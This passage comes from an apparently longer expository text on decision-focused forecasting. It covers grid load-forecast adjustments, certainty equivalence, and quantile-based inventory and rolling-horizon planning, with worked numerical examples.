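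In a variation on this problem, both decision-focused methods did worse than the others. Here the planner also needs to know the longest run of withdrawals at each station before anyone returns a bike, and the longest run of returns before anyone takes one. That adds 68 uncertain quantities, too many to estimate from 730 days, so the paper set them to fixed fractions of demand. The one-scenario formula does not preserve such a link between requirements, as the clinic's doses showed. Planning on all past days, regardless of weather or date, was among the best methods.

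### Load forecasts that operators raise by hand

Some electricity operators bias their load forecasts by rule of thumb because scheduling too little generation may mean cutting customers off, while scheduling too much wastes some fuel.

According to the California grid operator's market report for 2019, which Dias Garcia and colleagues quote, operators routinely raised the load forecast for the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets and ordered gas plants to start before the evening rise in demand. Operators were still raising forecasts in 2025, when they added an average of about 1,400 megawatts to the 15-minute forecast between 6 and 7 in the evening, according to California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). They added only 430 megawatts to the forecast for the 5-minute market, which runs closer to delivery. The evening adjustment was about 400 megawatts smaller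 than in the two previous years, but the largest morning adjustment grew from about 70 megawatts to 770.

A cost-based rule would set a smaller margin closer to delivery, because less can change in five minutes than in an hour. But most neighbouring areas in the same real-time market adjust more in the 5-minute market. The adjustments also serve other purposes, such as allowing for power plants that deviate from their schedules. The California adjustments have a cost of their own, since they help make evening prices higher in the 15-minute market than in the 5-minute one.

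After California's day-ahead market closes, grid operators check whether enough plants will be running. They can raise the forecast of net load (load minus wind and solar output) to cover a chosen percentile of its possible errors. In 2025 they chose the 97.5th percentile on 4 per cent of days, the 75th on 11 per cent and the 50th on 33 per cent, and made no adjustment on the other 52 per cent.

If each missing or surplus megawatt has a fixed cost, then by the critical fractile formula, covering the 97.5th percentile is right when a shortage costs 39 times as much per megawatt as a surplus, and covering the 75th is right when it costs 3 times as much. The operators may have had good reasons to treat some days as far more dangerous than others. A new reserve product for the same uncertainty is to cover the 90th percentile at first, and the operator will then assess whether to cover the 97.5th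 in every hour of every day. California ISO's market monitors think the rare use of the 97.5th percentile in 2025 suggests that the demand set for this product may be much too high in most hours.

High quantiles have also been hard to estimate in the same market. For one reserve product, the operator replaced a simple histogram with a form of quantile regression in which the margin depends on forecast conditions. The new requirements were lower on average, but they covered the actual errors less often than the 97.5 per cent target, and the regression coefficients differed significantly from zero in only 31 per cent of intervals. In a related test of whether each area has enough resources, coverage was 88 to 92 per cent against a target of 95, partly because the operator fitted the model to errors in forecasts made 45 to 55 minutes ahead. The test also covers intervals up to 102.5 minutes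 ahead, when forecasts are less certain.

### Fitting load and reserves together

The scheduling software takes a load forecast and a reserve requirement, which is the spare capacity that plants must be able to add or remove at short notice. Operators usually set the reserve requirement by a separate rule, such as a multiple of the standard deviation of past forecast errors. Dias Garcia and colleagues fit both numbers to minimize the cost of running the grid, using a search over trial parameters that they introduced for this purpose.

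The comparison covers three versions. The baseline forecasts load by least squares and sets reserves at 1.96 standard deviations of its forecast errors in each direction. The second keeps the least-squares load forecast and fits only the reserves to cost. The third fits both the load forecast and the reserves to cost. The loads were simulated, and each version was scored on 10,000 new observations. The three smallest grids in the table are standard test systems, with fits from 1,000 observations. The others are models based on the French grid in 2013 and on the European grid, fitted with 600 observations in 30 minutes of computing. A bus is a connection point on the network.

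| Test grid | Saving from fitting reserves only | Saving from fitting load and reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 24 buses | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 118 buses | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 300 buses | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| French grid, four cases (6,468 to 6,515 buses) | 1.6% to 8.9% | 2.0% to 9.8% |
| European grid, 9,241 buses | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| European grid, 13,659 buses | 7.6% | 8.0% |

On every grid in the table except the 300-bus one, fitting the reserves alone produced most of the saving. An operator reluctant to publish a biased load forecast could therefore have kept an ordinary one and reduced the saving by less than one percentage point.

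The savings also depended on computing time. On artificial grids made by joining copies of the 300-bus system, fitting both numbers saved 27.6 per cent at 1,800 buses after 12 hours of search. At 6,000 buses it saved 1.0 per cent after 4 hours and 2.9 per cent after 12, because the search had time for only a few steps. The best parameters would save more, since these fits were unfinished.

All of this gain comes from the choice of statistic. In the simulation, each location's load depends on its load one period earlier, and the forecasting model has exactly that form. Dias Garcia and colleagues report that least squares recovered coefficients very close to the true ones in the tests on the artificial grids. Even with a nearly perfect forecast of the mean, costs were up to 38 per cent higher than with the version that fitted both numbers.

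The baseline was easy to beat, however, because it sets reserves at the same multiple of the standard deviation whatever a power cut costs. None of the versions compared used both the error distribution and the costs to set reserves, and that simpler change might have achieved some of the saving. The simulated loads are also independent of one another, whereas a real heatwave raises load everywhere at once.

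In experiments on a single-location grid, fitting only the reserves raised the upward reserve, which covers unexpectedly high load. Fitting the load forecast as well raised the forecast well above the mean, cut the upward reserve and increased the downward one, since load was then more likely to fall below the plan. An operator who raises the load forecast by hand without changing the reserve rule may therefore be paying twice for some of the same protection.

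In another version of that experiment, the spread of load changed over time with a variable that the operator could observe. Letting the reserves depend on that variable reduced costs and left much less to gain from also biasing the load forecast. The bias had partly compensated for a reserve rule that could not respond to changes in risk.

Across 100 repetitions at each sample size, the versions fitted to cost also needed more than about 150 observations to beat the baseline reliably. With 50 to 120 observations, the version that fitted both numbers had much more variable costs because it overfitted the small samples.

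### When the model is right

Overfitting is one sign that fitting to cost uses data less efficiently. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) works out when this matters by comparing three methods that use the same past data. The first estimates the distribution of outcomes by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the past data most probable, and then finds the best decision for that distribution. The second picks the parameters whose decisions would have cost least in the past. The third picks the decision that would have cost least, without modeling the distribution.

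If the assumed family of distributions contains the true one, the regret of all three methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. Regret here means the cost above that of the best decision for the true distribution, not above that of the best decision in hindsight. With enough data, maximum likelihood has the lowest regret and the method with no model has the highest. This ordering applies to more than average regret, since maximum likelihood is also the least likely of the three to exceed any given level of regret.

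Costs are nearly flat around the best decision. A small error in the estimated parameters causes a proportional error in the decision, and the extra cost grows with the square of that error. Average regret therefore depends on the variance of the estimates, and in large samples no standard estimator has a lower variance than maximum likelihood. The same ranking of estimators holds when the decision has constraints and when it depends on observable information.

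One can calculate the difference for a newsvendor. Suppose daily demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and the stall loses £6 for each unit it is short and £1 for each unit left over. The best order costs £31.59 a day on average. An owner who uses 100 days of records to estimate the mean and standard deviation, then orders the 6/7-quantile of that bell curve, loses about 25p a day more than this. One who orders the 6/7-quantile of the records themselves loses about 38p more. Choosing the bell curve's parameters to minimise cost on those records would also lose about 38p more, because every possible order is the best one for some bell curve.

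The difference of thirteen pence is small, but the gap widens for rarer events. If a shortage cost 99 times as much as a surplus, using the sample quantile would produce nearly four times as much regret as using the fitted curve.

The ranking reverses if the assumed family is wrong. The regret of the method with no model still falls to zero as data accumulate. Maximum likelihood and fitting the parameters to cost can both level off at a positive regret, and maximum likelihood's is at least as high.

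How soon the reversal matters depends on how wrong the model is. Suppose demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50, so that most days are quiet and a few are very busy. An owner who assumes a bell curve eventually orders about 103 instead of 97, which costs about 36p a day more. With 100 days of records, assuming a bell curve and ordering the sample quantile both lose roughly £1.50 a day on average. With fewer days, the bell curve does slightly better, even though it is the wrong model. With 1,000 days, it loses about 47p a day and the sample quantile about 15p.

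Elmachtoub and colleagues also ran newsvendor and portfolio experiments, which confirmed the theoretical ranking of the methods in large samples and showed similar tendencies in smaller ones. Their result does not support ordering mean demand, because the best-performing method accurately estimates the whole distribution, and the owner still has to order the right quantile of that distribution.

### Linear costs and fast learning

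When the cost is linear in the uncertain quantity, the mean is the right statistic, and an accuracy-trained forecast already estimates it. Fitting to decision cost can then help only if the model is too limited to represent the true mean, by shifting its errors to where they harm decisions less. If the model isn't limited in this way, fitting to cost can lead to worse decisions. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) proves that in such problems the regret from ordinary forecasts shrinks much faster, as data accumulate, than the regret from forecasts fitted directly to decisions.

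The courier example shows why. Suppose the courier sees a traffic reading each morning that is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 8. The motorway's mean time is 30 minutes plus the reading, and the back road always takes 34 minutes, so the courier should switch to the back road at a reading of 4. If the estimated motorway time is one minute too high at every reading, the courier switches at 3 instead. The courier then takes the wrong route one day in eight and loses half a minute on average on those days, or about 4 seconds a trip overall. With four times as much data, the typical error in the estimate halves. The courier is then wrong half as often and loses half as much time on each wrong trip, so the regret falls to a quarter.

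The courier could instead ignore the line and choose the switching point that would have given the shortest total driving time in the past. Two nearby switching points lead to different routes only on the few days with readings between them, and random delays on those days easily hide the small difference in average time. In this example, reducing the regret to a quarter requires about eight times as much data.

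The proof relies on how often two decisions are nearly tied, since that is when a small forecasting error changes the choice. Hu and colleagues show that near-ties cannot be arbitrarily common in any one problem. They regard the result as good news for practice because ordinary forecasting models are quick to train and easy to interpret.

Least squares loses its advantage when the model is wrong. Liu modifies the traveller example by adding 5 to the cost of the variable route at every weather reading below 1. The traveller already avoids the route at those readings, so no decision should change. But a least-squares line fitted to the new data would shift to follow the higher costs, which could move the switching point. A line fitted to minimize decision cost would not need to move. A courier should therefore fit a line by least squares if driving times really follow one, and distrust that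 line if they do not.

### Quantities that move together

Perfect forecasts of every mean can also lead to a bad decision if the cost depends on a product of uncertain quantities that vary together. Suppose dry and wet years are equally likely, and wheat yields 2 tonnes a hectare in a dry year and 4 in a wet one. Neighbouring farms have the same weather, so the price is £300 a tonne in a dry year and £150 in a wet one, and wheat earns £600 a hectare every year. The mean yield is 3 tonnes and the mean price is £225, so planning software that multiplies the two forecasts projects £675 a hectare for wheat. If barley reliably earns £640, the farmer plants wheat and earns £40 a hectare less than with barley.

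More data or a more flexible model of the yield or the price will not help, because both forecasts are already right. Fitting to cost lowers one of them, and any price forecast below about £213 makes the software choose barley. The farmer could get the same result with a least-squares forecast of revenue per hectare, which is £600, if the software accepts a revenue instead of a yield and a price.

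The simulated experiments described above do not measure gains like this one, because the random part of demand is independent across clients in the resource and shipment problems, and the simulated loads are independent across locations on the grids.

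## Multi-period problems where one statistic is still enough

When unsold stock carries over, as the grocer's tins do, each order affects later ones. In two classical cases, one statistic is still enough to make the optimal decision every week. If costs are quadratic, that statistic is the mean. If a firm reorders regularly and its customers wait for late deliveries, it is a quantile of total demand over several weeks.

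### Two weeks at a brewery

A small brewery normally brews 100 crates a week. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the crates it brews above that rate in weeks 1 and 2, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the demand above 100. All four can be negative. Measure stock from its target level, starting at $s_0$, so that

$$s_1 = s_0 + u_1 - d_1, \qquad s_2 = s_1 + u_2 - d_2.$$

Overtime or idle time costs $u^2$ pence, and missing the stock target by $s$ costs $s^2$ pence. The brewery sets each week's output before it knows that week's demand, and wants to minimise the average of $u_1^2 + s_1^2 + u_2^2 + s_2^2$.

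It is easiest to start with week 2, when the brewery already knows $s_1$. Let $m_2$ and $v_2$ be the mean and variance of $d_2$. The average of a squared number is the square of its mean plus its variance, so the expected cost of week 2 is

$$u_2^2 + (s_1 + u_2 - m_2)^2 + v_2.$$

The variance does not depend on $u_2$, so the best choice is $u_2 = (m_2 - s_1)/2$, exactly as if demand were certain to equal its mean. The remaining cost is $(s_1 - m_2)^2/2 + v_2$. Adding this to the costs of week 1, with independent demands, gives

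$$u_1^2 + (s_0 + u_1 - m_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(s_0 + u_1 - m_1 - m_2)^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}v_1 + v_2.$$

Again the variances only add a constant. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$u_1 = 0.6\,(m_1 - s_0) + 0.2\,m_2.$$

Suppose stock is on target and mean demand is 110 crates this week and 120 next week. The brewery should brew 110 crates now, whether demand is certain or has a standard deviation of 20 crates each week. The uncertainty raises the average cost of the two weeks from £3 to £13.

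The demands need not be independent. If a busy first week makes a busy second week more likely, the constant changes but $u_1$ stays the same.

The plan also shows 110 crates for week 2, but the brewery should not commit to that yet. If 130 customers come in week 1, stock will be 20 crates below target, and the rule for week 2 will then give 120. Brewing 110 regardless would cost £2 more on average. Planning on the mean is optimal only for the next step, so the brewery has to replan each week with the latest stock and forecast.

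The rule also gives the cost of a forecast error. If this week's forecast is 10 crates out, the average cost rises by 90p. The same error in next week's forecast adds only 10p, because the brewery can still correct for it.

### The paint factory

This result is called certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon proved it in 1956. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957), Theil showed that, under certain conditions, the first action of the best strategy is the same as if every uncertain element equalled its mean. In a later lecture in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he gave these conditions as a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and credited Simon with the original theorem. By linear constraints he meant equations like the brewery's stock balance, not limits on capacity.

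Simon was working with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on production planning for a Pittsburgh paint factory, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, explains that they wanted a rule that needed only the mean of future sales because factories seldom had enough data to estimate the whole distribution, and a manager had to be able to work out the answer by hand. The team reported that setting up the rule took three hours with a desk calculator, and applying it took five minutes a month.

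*Forecasting Requirements from the Business Standpoint* (Holt, 1960) gives the factory's rule, which, like the brewery's, puts less weight on forecasts further ahead. One more gallon in this month's sales forecast raises this month's production by 0.463 gallons. One more gallon in the forecast for two months ahead raises it by 0.111, and one more for four months ahead raises it by 0.013. The weights in the hiring rule shrink more slowly, because hiring and laying off workers is expensive. Holt also calculated that the cost of forecast errors falls quickly as the forecast reaches further ahead.

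The team estimated that the rule would have cut the factory's costs by 8.5 per cent a year. More than twenty years later, *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule* found no company that reported using it. It also recalculated the original comparison and showed that the factory could have made nearly all of the saving with a single change to its buffer stock. The sales forecasts mattered much less than the factory's target stock level, which in a quadratic model is part of the cost function, not the forecast.

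### Separate forecasters and planners

Under certainty equivalence, the forecaster can ignore costs and give the planner only the mean of the distribution. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks this numerically by raising the standard deviation of the random shocks from 0 to 3. The decision rule stays the same, while the expected cost rises with the variance. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, show that a planner who wants a rule that is robust to errors in the model can adjust only the forecasts and keep the optimisation step unchanged.

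"Replace every random quantity by its mean" is an ambiguous instruction, however. In *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, van de Water and Willems (1981) point out that one can describe the same system with a random quantity or with its square root, and that the two descriptions lead to different plans. The wind turbine in an earlier section had the same problem, because the power at the mean wind speed was not the mean power. Van de Water and Willems suggest another definition, which is to find the best decision for each possible outcome and average those decisions. For the brewery, this gives the rule above, because the best output is a linear function of demand. For the station stall, it gives 94 sandwiches, the mean demand, but the best order is 140.

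### When the mean is no longer enough

For the mean to be enough, the random quantity must be added to or subtracted from the stock, as demand is, rather than multiply the amount produced. Suppose a fault ruins half of the beer in half of all batches, and the brewery wants to end up with exactly 100 crates. The mean yield is 75 per cent, so a planner who treats it as certain would brew 133 crates. The best amount is 120, because brewing more also makes the result more variable. The average squared miss is 1,000 for 120 crates and 1,111 for 133.

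A limit on output also breaks the result, even if the plan stays within it. Suppose the brewery can brew at most 110 crates in week 2, and that demand in week 1 is equally likely to be 90 or 130. The plan based on the means is still 110 crates in both weeks, which is allowed. But if demand turns out to be 130, the brewery will want to brew 120 in week 2 and will not be able to, so it should brew about 112 in week 1. The loss from ignoring this is small here, at 9p out of an average cost of £14, but it can be much larger. In an example from the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence*, only two actions are possible, and planning on the mean can cost almost three times as much as the best action.

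Lopsided costs cause a bigger problem in the brewery example. Suppose it is week 2, stock is on target, demand is equally likely to be 100 or 140, and falling below the stock target now costs six times as much as exceeding it by the same amount. A planner who treats the mean of 120 as certain would brew 117 crates, at an average cost of about £20. The best output is 127 crates, which costs £16. A forecast of 131 would lead the planner to brew 127. But if the brewery started the week with 20 spare crates, the right forecast would be 133, so the forecaster would have to know the stock as well as the demand.

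### Ordering when customers wait

Most shops and warehouses have lopsided costs of this kind, and Holt noted that a firm with a buffer stock needs to know the upper tail of its forecast errors. If costs are proportional to the size of the surplus or shortage, and customers wait when stock runs out, the answer is again simple.

A wholesaler sells heating pumps to plumbers. It orders every Monday, and each order arrives $L$ weeks later, before that week's sales begin. Plumbers who find no pumps in stock wait for the next delivery. Each pump left at the end of a week costs $h$ to hold, and each plumber still waiting costs $b$. Placing an order costs nothing.

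The wholesaler should keep track of its inventory position, which is the stock on the shelf plus the pumps on order minus the plumbers waiting. Let $S$ be this position just after Monday's order in week $t$. By week $t+L$, every pump in $S$ will have arrived, and nothing ordered later will have. In the meantime, plumbers will have asked for $D$ pumps in total, from the start of week $t$ to the end of week $t+L$. The stock minus the waiting plumbers at that point is $S - D$, whatever the mix of shelf stock and pumps on order was at the start. The cost for that week is therefore

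$$h\,(S - D)^+ + b\,(D - S)^+,$$

which is the newsvendor cost with $h$ as the overage cost and $b$ as the underage cost. The best $S$ satisfies

$$P(D \le S) = \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

This $S$, called the order-up-to level or base-stock level, is a quantile of total demand over $L+1$ weeks, the lead time plus the week until the next order.

If demand has the same distribution every week, the best $S$ does not change. Each Monday, the position is below $S$ by the previous week's demand, so the wholesaler can always return to $S$ by ordering that amount. This minimizes each week's cost and therefore the total. The purchase price does not affect the best $S$, because the wholesaler eventually has to buy a pump for every plumber who wants one.

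### Weekly quantiles do not add up

Suppose weekly demand for pumps is independent and follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The lead time is one week, holding a pump costs £1 a week and a waiting plumber costs £9, so the fractile is 0.9. Demand over two weeks has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{2}$, or about 28.3, and its 0.9-quantile is

$$200 + 1.28 \times 28.3 \approx 236.$$

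The 0.9-quantile for a single week is about 125.6. Doubling it gives 251, which is too high because two busy weeks rarely fall back to back. That level covers two weeks' demand 96.5 per cent of the time, which would be right if a waiting plumber cost nearly £28 a week.

| Order-up-to level | How the wholesaler chose it | Chance of covering demand | Average cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 0.9-quantile of one week's demand | 0.4% | £670 |
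| 200 | Mean of two weeks' demand | 50% | £113 |
| 236 | 0.9-quantile of two weeks' demand | 90% | £50 |
| 251 | Two weekly 0.9-quantiles added together | 96.5% | £55 |

The worst mistake is to forget the extra week. Textbooks often call the total "lead-time demand", and a planner who takes that to mean one week of demand will almost always keep plumbers waiting. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) avoids the confusion by defining the total as demand from period $t$ to period $t+L$ inclusive, which is $L+1$ periods.

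Adding weekly quantiles can also underestimate the quantile of the total. Suppose a spare part sells 100 units in 8 per cent of weeks and none in the rest. The 0.9-quantile for one week is zero, so adding the quantiles for two weeks gives zero. If the weeks are independent, the chance of no sales in both is only about 85 per cent, so the 0.9-quantile for the total is 100.

If the wholesaler's software accepts only weekly forecasts and adds them up, the forecaster could enter 118 for each week, which is half of 236 and the 0.82-quantile of weekly demand. That number is right only for a lead time of one week. It should be 126 with no lead time and 113 with a lead time of three weeks. It would also change if busy weeks tended to follow one another. If the two weeks' demands always rose and fell together, adding the weekly quantiles would be correct. A forecaster should therefore fit the quantile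 to past totals over the lead time plus one week, which accounts for both the lead time and any dependence between weeks.

### When looking one week ahead is enough

The wholesaler's rule sets each week's order without considering later weeks. Operations researchers call such a rule myopic. *The Finite Horizon Nonstationary Stochastic Inventory Problem* describes it as ordering as though the firm could sell back whatever is left at the end of the period for its full purchase price. That assumption is harmless if the firm would have bought the same units in the next period anyway.

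The rule can also be optimal if demand changes over time. Suppose the best level for each week, calculated separately, never falls from one week to the next. The position after a week's sales is then never above the next week's level, so the wholesaler can always reach that level by ordering more. Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, credit this condition to Arthur Veinott's 1965 work. Veinott's *Optimal Policy for a Multi-Product, Dynamic, Nonstationary Inventory Problem* covers many products, changing costs and limits on budget and storage, and does not generally assume that demand is independent from week to week. Two of its theorems were false as stated, and Veinott published *A Correction* with a stronger condition.

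If the level falls, the firm can have too much stock and no way to return it. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-week example with lost sales, no lead time and free units. Each sale earns 1, and each unit left at the end of a week costs 1 to hold. Demand in the first week is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and there is none in the second. Considering only the first week gives a fractile of 1/2 and a stock of 50. But a unit left after the first week is also left after the second, so it costs 2 in total. The fractile is therefore 1/3 and the best stock is 33.3, which earns 16.7 on average, against 12.5 for a stock of 50.

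A fall in the level matters only if leftovers can exceed the new level. In one of their calculations, the level fell from 17 to 11, but demand was never below 12, so leftovers could not exceed the new level and looking one week ahead was still optimal. In another, the level fell from 16 to 1, and leftovers had a 71 per cent chance of exceeding the new level. The best stock was then six units below the one-week quantile. They prove that, in this setting, looking further ahead can justify ordering less than the one-week quantile but never more.

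### Lost sales

If customers leave instead of waiting, and there is no lead time, a quantile can still be optimal. The costs differ from the stall's because unsold stock can be sold later. Suppose a tin costs the grocer £1, sells for £1.50 and costs 2p a week to store. If the grocer threw away unsold tins every week, the fractile would be 0.50/1.50, or 1/3. But a tin kept for next week saves the grocer from buying another, so the overage cost is only the 2p, and the fractile is 0.50/0.52, or about 0.96.

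When there is a lead time and unmet demand is lost, the inventory position is not enough to choose the best order. Suppose the pump wholesaler's plumbers go elsewhere if there are no pumps, and that its position after ordering is 236. If 80 pumps are on the shelf and 156 are on order, and 110 plumbers come this week, the wholesaler sells 80 pumps and starts next week with 156. If 200 are on the shelf and 36 are on order, it sells 110 and starts next week with 126. If the plumbers waited, both cases would lead to 126. The best order therefore depends on how many pumps are on the shelf and how many are on order, and with a long lead time it depends on the size of every order on its way.

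Many firms use the quantile anyway. Zipkin (2008), in *Old and New Methods for Lost-Sales Inventory Systems*, tested several rules of thumb for this problem and found most were reasonable, but the order-up-to rule from the waiting-customer case "performs badly". Its main fault is that it orders too much, because it treats lost customers as if they were still waiting. This matters less when a lost sale is very expensive, since the firm then holds enough stock to lose few sales. *Optimality gap of constant-order policies decays exponentially in the lead time* (2014) reviews a proof that the rule becomes optimal as the cost of a lost sale grows relative to the holding cost.

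With a very long lead time, a much cruder rule works well, in which the firm orders the same amount every week, whatever its stock. So much happens before an order arrives that today's stock hardly helps to predict what the shelf will need. The same paper proves that the extra cost of the best constant order shrinks exponentially as the lead time grows.

Liu and colleagues instead use a quantile of the shortage when a new order arrives. Their ordering system, built at the Chinese retailer JD.com, simulates many possible sequences of demand, removes lost customers from each one, and calculates the resulting shortage. The order is roughly the critical fractile of that shortage, adjusted for the time a surplus takes to sell. They tested the system on InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 ordering problems scored by profit as a share of what the firm would earn by meeting all demand immediately with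 no leftovers. With artificial demand and a four-week lead time, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the benchmark's order-up-to rule with a cap on order size. The system also uses better forecasts, so not all of the gain comes from using a quantile of the shortage.

### Fixed order costs and capacity limits

If each delivery costs a fixed amount, the wholesaler should not order every week. Raising its position from 230 to 236 saves very little and might cost £200 in delivery charges. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that the best policy is to order only when the position is below a lower level $s$, and then to order up to an upper level $S$. The wholesaler cannot get both levels from a single quantile of demand, because the gap between them depends on the delivery charge.

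Petropoulos and colleagues describe a simple approximation for firms that monitor their stock continuously. The quantile sets the reorder point, and the order size comes from a formula that ignores uncertainty, $\sqrt{2k\lambda/h}$, where $k$ is the delivery charge and $\lambda$ is average demand. With a delivery charge of £200, the formula gives an order of 200 pumps. A wholesaler that monitors continuously does not have to wait until Monday to reorder, so the quantile no longer has to cover the extra week, and the wholesaler should order 200 pumps whenever its position falls to about 126. Ignoring uncertainty, ordering 200 pumps every two weeks costs £200 a week in deliveries and storage, compared with £250 for ordering 100 every week.

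If the supplier's capacity is limited, the policy still needs only one number, the level to order up to, but that number is higher. Suppose the wholesaler's supplier can send at most 110 pumps a week. After a week with 140 sales, the position stays 30 below the level, and it may take several weeks to recover. The right level is the 0.9-quantile of the sum of two weeks' demand and the shortfall the supplier has not yet made up, roughly 250 pumps instead of 236. A forecaster who knew the demand distribution, the lead time and the two costs, but not the capacity limit, would still report 236.

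## Replanning each period from a single forecast path

A farm can sell the 100 kilowatt-hours in its battery to the grid on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. Energy still in the battery on Wednesday night is worth nothing, because the solar panels will refill it on Thursday. Monday's price is 21p a kilowatt-hour. Tuesday's is equally likely to be 10p or 30p. Wednesday's is equally likely to be zero or 36p, whatever Tuesday's price is. The farm learns each day's price that morning.

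To make a rolling plan, the farm first forecasts one price for each day ahead. These prices form a forecast path, here the means, 20p for Tuesday and 18p for Wednesday. The farm then finds the best plan for all three days as though the path were certain. That plan is to sell everything on Monday for £21. The farm carries out Monday's part and discards the rest. On Tuesday it would plan again using that day's price, any energy left in the battery and a new forecast for Wednesday.

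Powell and Ghadimi (2022), in *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation*, list other names for this method, including receding horizon procedure and model predictive control. Grid operators, airlines and retailers use it, as do car navigation systems, which recalculate the route whenever their traffic estimates change.

### What replanning repairs and what it cannot

Selling on Monday loses the farm an average of £3 compared with waiting. A farm that waits can sell on Tuesday if the price is 30p and otherwise hold until Wednesday, when the price averages 18p, so waiting is worth an average of 24p a kilowatt-hour. The forecast path leaves out this gain because it treats Tuesday's price as certain to be 20p, in which case the farm would gain nothing by keeping the choice between Tuesday and Wednesday open.

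Now suppose that Monday's price is 19p. The farm plans to hold the energy and sell it on Tuesday. If Tuesday's price is 10p, the farm plans again and keeps the energy because Wednesday's forecast is higher. By replanning, it earns 24p on average, 4p more than by committing to sell on Tuesday, although none of its plans included that gain.

Replanning can therefore correct a later step, but it cannot bring back energy that the farm has already sold. The rolling plan makes the right choice when Monday prices are below 20p or above 24p, but it sells too early when they are in between.

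Ghadimi and Powell (2022), in *Stochastic Search for a Parametric Cost Function Approximation*, describe the same problem for batteries connected to wind farms, whose forecasts change every few minutes. A planner who fixes today's forecast ignores the chance to delay a decision until a better forecast arrives. The planner could model how the forecast will change, but a 24-hour forecast adds 24 numbers to the description of the system, which makes the exact calculation far too large. The calculation is feasible in a smaller problem. *Decision making with dynamic probabilistic forecasts* (2021) found that a simulated wind-power producer who modelled how the forecasts would change earned 5 per cent more than one who used only point forecasts.

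The farm could use several scenarios instead of one path. The usual two-stage method takes the four possible pairs of prices for Tuesday and Wednesday, finds the best plan for each pair separately and averages the results. As Powell and Ghadimi point out, this lets every later decision depend on the whole scenario. If the prices are 10p on Tuesday and 36p on Wednesday, the farm waits for the 36p, and if they are 10p and then zero, it sells for 10p. On Tuesday, a real farm would see 10p in both cases and could not tell which price would follow.

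| How the farm values waiting | Value per kilowatt-hour | Effect on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| One path of mean prices | 20p | Sells too early at prices from 20p to 24p |
| Choosing each day on the prices seen so far | 24p | None |
| Four scenarios, each known in full after Monday | 28p | Holds on too long at prices from 24p to 28p |

A scenario tree gives the correct value. It branches each time the farm receives new information, and scenarios that look the same so far must share a decision. But the number of branches multiplies with every period, so planners can seldom solve a full tree.

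### Where the one-scenario proof relies on full knowledge

The one-scenario theorem covers two-stage problems with fixed prices and uncertain requirements, in which the planner learns everything before making any corrections. To see why the timing matters, suppose a mountain hut will need 10 extra gas bottles in the last week of the season if a school party comes, which has a probability of one half. A bottle costs £3 now, £4 next week, or £9 by helicopter in the last week, which is when the hut will find out whether the party is coming.

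Buying 10 bottles now costs £30, waiting until next week costs £40, and relying on the helicopter costs £45 on average. If the hut used a two-stage model, which assumes that everything is known after today, it would plan to buy bottles next week only if the party were coming. That plan would seem to cost £20 on average, so the hut would buy nothing now. Planning from a forecast of no demand leads to the same decision. But next week the hut still would not know whether the party was coming, so it would end up paying £40.

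The proof uses a separate price for one more bottle in each outcome. In a two-stage problem, the cost of corrections sets limits on these prices, and this step relies on full knowledge of the outcome. If the hut knew the outcome next week, it could buy exactly what it needed for £4 a bottle, so no price could exceed £4. The price is zero if the party stays away, so the average would be at most £2, and a £3 bottle would not be worth buying now.

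In reality, the hut must buy the same number of bottles next week whether or not the party is coming, so the £4 limit applies only to the average of the two prices. A price of £6 if the party comes and zero if it does not averages £3, which justifies buying now.

The averages still satisfy the limits, so the theorem survives for the first decision. The shorter argument from the two-stage case shows this more simply. Let $z$ be today's decision and $h_t$ the requirements that the planner learns in period $t$. The corrections $y_t$ must satisfy

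$$W_t y_t = h_t - T_t y_{t-1}, \qquad y_1 = z,$$

where the matrices and the prices of corrections are fixed. Let $V(z)$ be the lowest expected cost of the corrections when each one depends only on what the planner has learned so far. If $z^*$ is the best decision today, consider the path

$$h_2^* = T_2 z^*, \qquad h_3^* = h_4^* = \dots = 0,$$

and let $P(z)$ be the cost of the cheapest corrections on that path after decision $z$. A planner who chose $z$ could make those corrections and add to them, in each period, the ones that would have followed $z^*$. Together they meet every requirement. Because the path is known today, the combined corrections use no information before it arrives. Therefore

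$$V(z) \le P(z) + V(z^*).$$

Since $z^*$ has the lowest total expected cost, $f(z^*) \le f(z) + P(z)$, where $f$ is the cost of today's decision. On the path, $z^*$ needs no corrections and costs only $f(z^*)$, so it is optimal there too. For the hut, the path has a demand for 10 bottles next week, when the party cannot come, and none after that, which leads to the right purchase. Planning from the mean forecast of 5 bottles in the last week would cost £37.50.

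*Forecasting Outside the Box* states and proves its theorem for two stages only. The version for more stages gives only today's decision, so the planner needs a new path for each later one. It also sets every later requirement to zero, including known constants such as the capacity of next week's delivery. If the planner has to keep the real constants, there may be no demand forecast that works, as with the café's ice reservation. The argument does not cover uncertain prices, like those the farm faces.

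### Forecasts that depend on the stock

The path in the argument contains $z^*$, the best decision today, which usually depends on the stock the planner already has. The best forecast can therefore change when only the stock changes, as it did for the brewery with lopsided costs.

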